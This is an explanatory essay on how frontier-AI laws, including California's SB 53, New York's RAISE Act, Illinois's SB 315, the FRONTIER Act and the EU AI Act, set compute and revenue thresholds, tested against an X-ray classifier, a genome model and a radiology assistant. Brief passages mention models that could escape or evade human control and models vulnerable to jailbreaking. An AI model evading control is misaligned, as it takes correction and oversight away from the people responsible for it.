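# How AI regulation can cover frontier model training without burdening narrow medical and scientific tools

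## What a scope rule for AI has to separate

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) have at least two aims. Some regulate the training of the largest general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because legislators worry that these models could help someone build a weapon or could escape human control. Others regulate particular products, such as software that reads X-rays, because a wrong reading can injure a patient. A law's scope rules define which systems it covers. They are hard to draft because the large models and the specialised products use much the same technology. A rule meant for a handful of very large training runs may also cover a tool that diagnoses disease or predicts protein structures, or it may miss a specialised tool that is dangerous despite its modest size.

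A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and each law has to turn that loose idea into something a company can check. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares five attempts, which use different kinds of criteria. Two come from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump later revoked. One described models "applicable across a wide range of contexts" that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as designing biological weapons, and applying it took judgement. The other relied mainly on a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, which a company could check by calculation.

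Narrow AI, by contrast, performs one task or works in one field. A well-known example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. The boundary of the category is not sharp, because researchers can adapt a narrow model to new tasks. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a survey of nearly a hundred models by a research group that tracks computing trends, notes that researchers later adapted AlphaFold 2 to predict whether single changes in human proteins disrupt their function. Not all narrow models are small, either. In a separate dataset, Epoch AI found that the top protein language models, which learn general patterns from biological sequences, used about ten times as much computation in training as specialised tools like AlphaFold.

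Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it catches systems that do not pose the risk behind the rule, and under-inclusive when it misses systems that do. Fixing one error can easily worsen the other. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, shows this trade-off. The May 2024 version guarded against under-inclusion by covering any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could be expected to perform as well as one of that size. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped the performance test and added a cost floor of $100 million, which guarded against over-inclusion. Neither version addressed small models that might be worrying because of their subject. Hopkins argues in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* that a very small number of biological models merit the same government testing as frontier systems.

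### Rules about training and rules about use

A training-based rule places duties on a developer because of how it made a model, usually because the training run was very large. The rule can take effect before the model exists, whatever the model is for. A use-based rule places duties on a company because of what its product is for. Under medical device law, for example, a product's intended use, meaning the purpose its maker claims, largely decides whether software counts as a medical device and how strictly regulators review it. Image-recognition software for sorting holiday photographs is not a medical device, even if its design closely resembles that of a program for sorting X-rays.

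A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so a rule based on intended use can hardly apply until somebody turns the model into a product. A rule based on training can apply earlier, but the size of a training run is not evidence that a tool reads scans correctly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) therefore proposes using the size of the run as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination. Under this proposal, most requirements in a full body of AI law would not depend on the size of the run.

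### Measuring a training run

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), arithmetic steps such as additions and multiplications, used to train a model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so one chip running at that rate for a week would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

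For large language models there is a convenient estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numerical values inside the model), and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. A token is a unit of data, such as a word fragment or a single letter of DNA.

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains where the six comes from. In the forward pass, the model processes a token and produces a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to adjust the parameters to reduce the error. For each layer, it calculates how the error depends on that layer's parameters and how it depends on that layer's inputs. Each of these calculations takes about two operations per parameter, so the backward pass takes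 about four and the two passes together take about six.

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, adopts the formula in its guidance on the EU's 2024 AI Act, the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). In one of its examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

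The shortcut does not suit networks that apply the same parameters many times to a single input, as many image classifiers do. For those, Epoch AI starts from the compute used in one forward pass, triples it to include the backward pass, and multiplies by the number of training examples and the number of times training runs through the full set. A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission accepts any method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

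### Why lawmakers count compute

Legislators would like to measure how dangerous a model is or, failing that, how capable it is. Compute is a substitute for these measures. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and the size of its prediction errors, and models with smaller errors tend to be more capable.

A compute threshold has three practical advantages. Developers can easily measure compute, and the Commission notes that this single figure reflects both the model's size and the quantity of its training data. They can also estimate it before training begins, which gives a regulator time to act, whereas capability tests require a trained model and the number of users is known only after release. Finally, only an expensive project can reach a very high total, so a high threshold spares university groups and small firms.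 According to *Legal Considerations*, a run above 10^26 FLOP cost more than $100 million at the time of SB 1047.

The main weakness, according to the same paper, is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Compute has become a less reliable proxy for capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. A small amount of this extra training put o1 far ahead of OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o on tests of science and mathematics. Using the same compute for more of the ordinary initial training would have made almost no difference. Two models trained with nearly the same total compute can therefore differ widely in capability.

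Supporters of thresholds concede much of this. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre that shares its main title with Heim and Koessler's paper, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the correlation has weakened. They still consider compute the best measure available before a model's release, and recommend using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability. This is a reasonable defence of using compute to choose which developers to question, but a much weaker defence of using it to decide what safeguards a model needs. A further difficulty for scientific tools is that the compute total does not reflect subject matter. A trillion operations on DNA add as much to it as a trillion on English text, although they produce very different abilities.

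There is also no agreed standard for which compute counts towards a threshold. The AI Act's preamble includes compute used for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on more specialised data, and for generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the large initial training run, known as pre-training, partly because the scaling laws are based on it and partly because so many downstream firms fine-tune the same model. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would leave out versions of a model that the developer trained and then discarded. These choices could determine whether a rule covers a developer close to the threshold, but they don't affect a developer several orders of magnitude below it.

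### Three test systems

Three systems of very different sizes make it possible to compare laws on equal terms.

System A is a chest X-ray classifier, a program that takes an image and estimates the probability of conditions such as pneumonia. Suppose that one forward pass takes 6 billion FLOP and that the developer trains it on 200,000 images, going through the set 30 times. These inputs are illustrative. The calculation is

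6 × 10^9 × 3 × 200,000 × 30 ≈ 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP.

An A100 would finish the job in about six minutes at full speed, or about 15 minutes at the 40% utilisation that Epoch AI suggests for networks other than large language models.

System B is a genome model with the dimensions of Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a research organisation, built with university and industry partners. Evo 2 learns from DNA sequences to predict the effects of mutations, including variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, and it can also generate new sequences. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, give it 40.3 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion training tokens, so that

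6 × 40.3 × 10^9 × 9.3 × 10^12 ≈ 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP,

which matches their own estimate. The token count needs a little care. Their dataset holds about 8.8 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA, and each letter is one token, so training must have passed over some of the data more than once. The version in *Nature*, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), rounds the number to 9 trillion, which would lower the result only to about 2.2 × 10^24. The formula is itself approximate here, since Evo 2's architecture differs from that of a standard language model.

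System C is a hypothetical assistant that drafts radiology reports. Its developer takes a general-purpose model that another company trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it on radiology material with a further 5 × 10^22 FLOP. This adds less than 0.02% to the original training compute, which is light even for fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler put the usual figure at around 1% of pre-training compute.

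| System | Training compute | Time on one A100 at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| A: chest X-ray classifier | 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP | about 6 minutes |
| B: genome model | 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP | about 230 years |
| C: radiology assistant, fine-tuning only | 5 × 10^22 FLOP | about 5 years |
| C: radiology assistant, including the original model | just over 3 × 10^26 FLOP | about 30,000 years |

Systems A and B are both narrow, but System B takes about 20 million times as much compute. System C's total depends on what is counted, but its medical purpose is the same either way. The radiology firm's own work comes to 5 × 10^22 FLOP, well below System B's total. Including everything that went into the finished model brings it to more than a hundred times System B's total.

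### How a control spreads

A control designed for frontier models can reach other systems in several ways, most obviously through a broad definition. Unclear wording is another, because a company unsure whether a law covers its product may comply out of caution and bear the expense. *Legal Considerations* lists this among the drawbacks of leaving "frontier model" undefined.

A numerical threshold is clearer, but a fixed number becomes outdated. Heim and Koessler expect more developers with modest budgets to cross any given threshold as computing becomes cheaper. Better algorithms can also make the threshold under-inclusive, because a later model can match an earlier one with far less compute. *The role of compute thresholds* cites research finding that algorithmic improvements in language models were equivalent to doubling training compute about every nine months.

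A law also has to settle when a firm that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties for the result. SB 1047 used a fixed amount of additional compute, 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and its final version also set a minimum cost. The Commission compares the compute used for the modification with the compute used for the original model.

Two sets of rules can apply to one product. Under the AI Act, a company that puts its own general-purpose model into its own AI system and sells the system has duties for the model in addition to any duties for the system. If the product is medical, device law may add further duties.

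Controls on hardware do not depend on any particular model. Besides its threshold for training runs, Executive Order 14110 required reports on computing clusters that could perform more than a certain number of operations per second. Heim and Koessler observe that this type of limit applies to anyone who possesses the equipment, which can run finished models as well as train new ones. A genomics institute with a large enough cluster would have had to report it even if it never trained a general-purpose model.

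## California's frontier model law and the laws copied from it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) places duties on companies that train very large models, whether or not they own the hardware. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, making California the first US state with a law on frontier models. The law's definitions do not exempt medicine or science. The type of model, the compute used to train it and its developer's revenue determine whether the law covers a diagnostic tool or a genome model. New York and Illinois have since adopted nearly the same tests, and members of Congress have proposed similar federal ones.

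### The tests in the statute

SB 53 covers a system only if it is a foundation model. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A model that fails any of these conditions is outside the law, however much compute its developer used. The definitions do not specify how broad the data or how general the output must be.

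A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, a compute threshold that dates back to Executive Order 14110. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer, subject to a qualification that matters for System C.

Under the last test, a frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including revenue unrelated to AI. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it.

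Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

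Large frontier developers have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and review it every year. They must also summarise their risk assessments in each transparency report, and send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the state and federal texts.

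SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk limits what these duties mean for a medical product. It requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A radiology program that misreads a scan does none of these things, even if it repeats the mistake in hundreds of patients. Even if SB 53 covered a medical product, it would not duplicate a medical device review, because the duties it added would concern weapons, crime and loss of control.

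### Systems A and B under SB 53

System A, the chest X-ray classifier, fails the first test because its developer trained it on one type of image and it produces only a set of probabilities. It would also fail the compute test, because the threshold of 10^26 operations is about 900 million times its training compute.

System B is harder to classify. A model like Evo 2 is trained on genomes from all domains of life, so its data are broad in one sense, but they consist only of DNA. Predicting the effects of mutations and writing new sequences are distinct tasks, but the output always concerns DNA. A lawyer could argue either way about whether this counts as generality.

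This question does not need to be settled yet, because System B's 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP is about 1/44 of the threshold. A successor with 270 billion parameters and 62 trillion training tokens, each a little under seven times Evo 2's figure, would reach it. Its developer's duties would then depend entirely on the meaning of three undefined phrases in the definition of a foundation model.

### System C and the fine-tuning clause

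System C, the radiology assistant, is harder to classify under the statute. The statute's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an existing foundation model. The assistant's total therefore includes the 3 × 10^26 FLOP used to train the original model, which is already three times the threshold. This makes the assistant a frontier model if it still counts as a foundation model.

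The radiology firm could reply that it designed the assistant to draft radiology reports, not for generality of output. That argument has some force, but the original developer did design the model for generality, and such light fine-tuning would probably leave most of its general abilities in place.

The definition of a frontier developer gives the firm a better defence. It covers someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. The radiology firm used 5 × 10^22 FLOP, one two-thousandth of the 10^26 threshold. On the natural reading, the firm may have made a frontier model without becoming a frontier developer, and the duties apply only to frontier developers.

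A less natural reading would cover the firm. The law requires enough compute to meet the "technical specifications" of a frontier model, and those specifications include compute from the original training run. But this reading fits poorly with the words "the person has used", since a different company used that compute. It would also make anyone who slightly adjusted a very large, freely downloadable model a frontier developer. A court would have good reason to reject this reading, since the legislature's findings refer to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

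If it did prevail, the firm's obligations would depend on who owned it. An independent start-up would have to publish the short transparency report and report incidents. A subsidiary of a large scanner manufacturer would probably count as a large frontier developer, because its parent's revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold, and it would need a full catastrophic-risk framework for a tool that drafts radiology reports.

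The duties change if the company that trained the original model also builds the radiology assistant. That company is already a frontier developer, so releasing the assistant would require a transparency report, provided the assistant is still a foundation model. Two companies could therefore have different duties for identical products. This makes some sense, because the original developer knows far more about the model's dangerous abilities than a customer does.

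### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York adopted California's definitions by amending a law it had already passed. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She thought the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

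The original RAISE Act used different tests. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, a model had to meet both a 10^26-operation threshold and a compute cost above $100 million. A summary on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles, describes two features that SB 53 lacks. The act covered some smaller models trained on a frontier model's output, if the compute cost more than $5 million. It also excluded accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research from its definition of a large developer.

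New York's amended RAISE Act uses California's definition of a covered model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment also replaces the old test for large developers, which was based on compute spending, with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. For a medical company, revenue is easier to check than compute spending, but it measures the size of the whole business rather than the company's investment in frontier models.

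Illinois Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law built on the same template. It is the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Audits begin in 2028 under the engrossed text, the version of the bill that includes its first chamber's amendments.

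U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in mid-2026. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft defines a frontier model largely as the state laws do. But the draft would cover only frontier developers with gross revenue above $50 million, while the state laws set no revenue minimum for their lighter duties. It would also block states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development, which would probably suspend much of SB 53 and the laws modelled on it.

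The sponsors never introduced the draft under that name. In July 2026 they turned its frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

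| Law or bill | Models covered | Who has the heaviest duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | foundation models above 10^26 operations | frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | in force |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | same | same | takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | same | same | signed July 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | same, if the developer's revenue exceeds $50 million | large frontier developers, defined much as in the states | discussion draft |
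| FRONTIER Act | same | frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | pending in committee |

Systems A and B fall outside every law in the table, for the same reasons as in California. The copied laws are less clear than California's about System C. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* omits California's phrase about compute that "the person has used". It defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model, or initiates its training, "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". Those specifications count the original training run, so a radiology firm that fine-tunes a model above the threshold comes closer to meeting this definition than California's. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has similar wording.

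A court in Illinois would probably still consider only the firm's own training, because "using" most naturally describes what the firm itself did. But the Illinois law lacks the phrase that best supported the firm's reading, and cautious lawyers may advise it to comply anyway. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the three state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, so a medical company abroad would have to consider the least favourable wording among them. SB 1047 had avoided this doubt by setting a separate compute figure for fine-tuning.

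### From the veto to a narrower law

SB 53 grew out of the failure of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions.

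The objection about small but dangerous models applies to a system like B if a genome model could help somebody design a pathogen. The objection about high-risk settings applies to Systems A and C, whose errors can harm patients. A single threshold could hardly address both objections, because a dangerous genome model and the X-ray classifier have little in common except that both are smaller than a frontier model.

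Newsom then turned to a group of academic experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. They advised lawmakers to match the threshold to the purpose of each rule. They considered training compute the most attractive cost-based measure, but preferred to combine it with other measures for most purposes. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), commenting on an earlier draft in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, praised the experts for recognising that different policies need different criteria for inclusion. They gave the example of a law against algorithmic discrimination, which concerns a different set of systems and companies.

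Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, amended SB 53 a month after the report appeared. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* traces the new bill's focus on transparency to the report. Legislators then narrowed the bill further as opponents raised concerns. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the main changes raised the revenue figure for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and removed a requirement for independent audits.

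SB 53, the law Newsom signed, is therefore at least as concentrated on large models as SB 1047, the bill he vetoed, and it does not address his objection about specialised models. The legislature acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation. SB 53 does change the burden on companies, mainly requiring them to disclose what they do, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to adopt safety measures and be able to shut a model down. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies. Missing a few dangerous models does less damage to a law of this kind, as long as nobody assumes that the models it covers are the only dangerous ones.

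### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Critics of the 10^26 figure argue that it is already becoming a less reliable indicator of risk. An analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its latest models at the time fell below the threshold, but US government tests found them far more vulnerable than similar American models to hijacking and to jailbreaking (using prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

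Better algorithms will widen this gap. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says that algorithmic efficiency has historically doubled about every 16 months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 training operations when Newsom signed the law would take about 1.25 × 10^25 four years later. If efficiency doubled every nine months, the faster estimate for language models, it would take about 2.5 × 10^24. The foundation otherwise praises SB 53, but adds that a fixed threshold will keep covering older, less capable models.

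Distillation is a more direct way to stay under the threshold. A developer uses a large model to produce answers, then trains a smaller model to imitate them. SB 53 counts the compute used to train the smaller model but has no explicit rule for the compute used for the large one. If the smaller model takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, like the 3.8-billion-parameter model in the European Commission's example, its total is less than a thousandth of the threshold, whether it learned from web pages or from a frontier model's answers.

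A third gap is that SB 53 counts only the computing used to train a model and later modify it, not the computing used to run it. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 2 × 10^15 operations. Running it a thousand times and keeping the best answer takes about 2 × 10^18, and can considerably improve results on hard problems.

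Most of these criticisms show that the threshold will miss capable models, but give little reason to think that it catches harmless narrow ones. The proposed remedies are more likely to burden medical and scientific tools than the current threshold is, because covering more models usually means moving the threshold closer to those tools.

The number of covered models will also rise without any change in the law. Epoch AI has projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Crowell & Moring, citing the same figures, contrast them with the handful of models above the line when Illinois passed its law. Critics argue from this that 10^26 will soon stop identifying the frontier. Narrow tools would still have to qualify as foundation models to be covered, so the effect on medicine is likely to be indirect. As models above the threshold become a common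 base for other products, more medical companies will fine-tune them, and the doubt about System C's developer will affect more firms.

Defenders of the threshold, such as Heim and Koessler, answer that it is only an initial filter. SB 53 works roughly this way for large developers, whose frameworks must describe how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and how they apply safeguards in response. A large model that turns out to be harmless should need few safeguards. The defence is weaker for models below the threshold, since nobody has to assess them.

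Arnold and Bernardo accept that better algorithms and distillation may make a compute threshold obsolete, but they do not see this as a reason to abandon numerical thresholds. They give the usual reply, that the law needs a way for lawmakers to update them.

### Whether to raise or lower the threshold

California has a weak procedure for such updates. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria favour numbers like compute and revenue over tests of capability.

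The department can only advise, so the legislature must pass a new law to change the threshold, whereas the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators replaced this power with the yearly recommendations, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

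People also disagree about whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. If the aim is to cover only the most advanced developers of the day, the threshold must rise as training runs grow. If the aim is to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, it must fall as better algorithms let developers reach that ability with less compute. SB 53 leans towards the first aim, because the department's recommendations should keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development".

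Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and AI spending by regulation but could not lower them. The official would have to consider improvements in algorithms when setting a threshold, even though such improvements are often a reason to lower the one for compute. The bar on lowering thresholds gives universities and specialist firms good protection against a sudden expansion of the rules, but it leaves Congress to deal with the risk from efficient smaller models. The bill also needs a correction because its printed text gives the compute threshold as "10✖26", which evidently means 10^26 operations but would be 260 if read as multiplication.

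California may instead lower its threshold. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would toughen SB 53 and lower its threshold to 10^25 operations, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary by a supporter of the bill. System A would still fall far below the threshold. The radiology firm behind System C would have used only one two-hundredth of the new amount, so it would remain exempt under the natural reading of SB 53 if AB 1 kept the present wording.

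At a threshold of 10^25, System B would be much closer to the line, falling short by a factor of about 4.4, and a genome model with 85 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would exceed it. If efficiency gains led to further cuts, the threshold could fall to about 2.5 × 10^24 within a few years, close to the compute used to train Evo 2. The compute test would then give large scientific models almost no protection, and whether the law covered them would depend on its undefined phrases about breadth and generality. A legislature that intends to keep lowering the threshold should first decide whether a large model trained only on DNA counts as a foundation model.

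### Regulating developers instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose replacing model thresholds with regulation of the large companies at the frontier, identified by features such as very high spending on AI research and development. One company may have many models, which it constantly revises, combines and uses internally, so the compute used to train a single model can be a poor guide to what the company can do. Many of the relevant risks also depend on the company's conduct, such as how well it guards its models against theft. A spending trigger can also exempt start-ups and university groups without regulators having to check how they trained each system.

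The FRONTIER Act borrows part of this idea. To count as a large frontier developer under the bill, a company must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI-related development over the previous 36 months. The thresholds rise to $5 billion and $10 billion for "very large" developers, which would need continuing assessments by licensed outside organisations. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a press release from Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Franklin argues that tying coverage to substantial investment spares smaller innovators from "unnecessary federal red tape".

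For System C, a spending test is clearly better than a revenue test. Under the unfavourable reading of the Illinois law, the radiology firm owned by a large scanner manufacturer would be a large frontier developer because of its parent's revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would escape the heavier duties unless the group had also spent $1 billion on AI in three years. Few medical companies would spend that much fine-tuning other companies' models.

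A rule based only on the developer would work less well for the other two systems. If a start-up and a very large medical group each built System A, a test of company size would cover the group and exempt the start-up, even though the classifiers are the same. A spending test could have the same effect, because the U.S. House of Representatives text counts spending on any kind of AI development. A drug company that spent $350 million a year on narrow models would pass $1 billion within three years without training a single general-purpose model. The FRONTIER Act would still not cover that company, because the bill applies only to developers that have also trained a frontier model.

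*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* was also wary of generic thresholds based on the developer alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach could meet part of this concern by counting only spending on general-purpose AI, but the law would then have to define general-purpose AI, and models would still have to be classified to determine which spending counted. The law would also have to specify which models a company's duties covered, since a company like Google develops both frontier models and AlphaFold. A duty to protect all its important models from theft might extend to AlphaFold, while SB 53's framework duty applies only to frontier models.

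Narrow tools are therefore best protected when a law applies only to large developers of frontier models, as SB 53's heaviest duties do, and measures a developer's size by its spending on AI. This does not address Newsom's concern about specialised models. A non-profit institute could build a genome model capable of helping to design a dangerous virus and still fall below both the compute and spending thresholds.

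## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act covers much smaller models than California's SB 53 does. Some of its duties begin at about 10^23 FLOP of training compute, a thousandth of California's threshold and well below the amount used to train System B, the genome model. These duties apply only to general-purpose models, so most narrow tools are not covered. The Act also has exemptions for scientific research, which California's law lacks.

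### Models and systems

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is the product a company builds around one or more models, such as a chatbot or a program for drafting radiology reports.

The rules for AI systems depend on how people will use the systems. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk, from banned practices to uses with little or no risk. Many medical products are in the high-risk level, and legislators postponed the rules for that level in 2026. The rules for general-purpose models are in a separate chapter and apply regardless of the model's purpose.

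The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI only by the risk of its uses, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025). The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, later added the chapter on general-purpose models to cover models like the ones behind ChatGPT.

### The test for a general-purpose model

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition depends on what the model can do, while California's similarly worded definition of a foundation model depends partly on what the developer designed the model to do. A developer who says it built a model only for radiology therefore has a weaker argument under the Act than under California law.

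The Act does not explain how to count distinct tasks. While legislators were still negotiating, Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) examined four ways of using the idea to tell general systems from fixed-purpose ones, based on quantity, performance, adaptability and emergence. The European Commission decided in its July 2025 guidelines that it could not list the relevant tasks, and adopted a simpler test. Under paragraph 17, the indicative criterion for a general-purpose model has two parts:

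- its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP; and
- it can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

The compute figure comes from the Act's preamble, which treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and considers that no other type of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

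The Commission had first proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts. It raised the number because its examples of models below 10^23 came from universities and research non-profits, and it did not think such models were typical of those the Act should cover. This is some evidence that the Commission wants to leave academic work alone, although the guidelines contain no general exclusion for universities.

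Paragraph 20 allows exceptions to the criterion. A model that meets it is not general-purpose if it lacks generality or can perform only a narrow set of tasks, while one that does not meet it can still be general-purpose if it has the necessary range. The developer makes this judgement itself and does not need permission. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

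### Large models that fall outside

The guidelines give eight examples of models that use 10^24 FLOP, ten times the compute figure, and still fall outside if they can competently perform only their own narrow tasks. These models:

- transcribe speech
- generate speech from text
- increase the resolution of images
- fill in damaged or missing parts of images
- play chess or video games
- model weather patterns or physical systems
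- compose music from text prompts
- generate sound effects

The chess and weather models fail the second part of the criterion because they do not produce language or turn text into pictures. The Commission treats the others as meeting the criterion but excludes them under paragraph 20. The transcription model, for instance, produces text, but the only task it does well is transcribing speech.

The weather example shows that a very large model of a physical system can stay outside the chapter. None of the examples is medical or biological, though, and none performs many tasks within a single field. Suppose a hospital group trains a language model with 7 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The model summarises patient records, answers doctors' questions, drafts letters and assigns billing codes. These tasks are all medical, but they are distinct, and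 a model that can do them can probably write about other subjects too, so the hospital group would be wise to assume that the chapter covers its model.

System A, the chest X-ray classifier, is clearly not covered, because it uses about a 900,000th of the compute figure and produces only probabilities. System B uses about 22 times the figure, so its compute does not exempt it here, as it does in California. Whether the rules cover it depends on how general it is and on whether DNA counts as language, which is disputed.

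System C, the radiology assistant, is hard to describe as narrow because it writes text and probably keeps most of the original model's general abilities. It is more useful for the radiology firm to ask whether the law treats it as the model's provider. The Act uses that term for whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name.

### What the two tiers require

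The European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises the basic duties of every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

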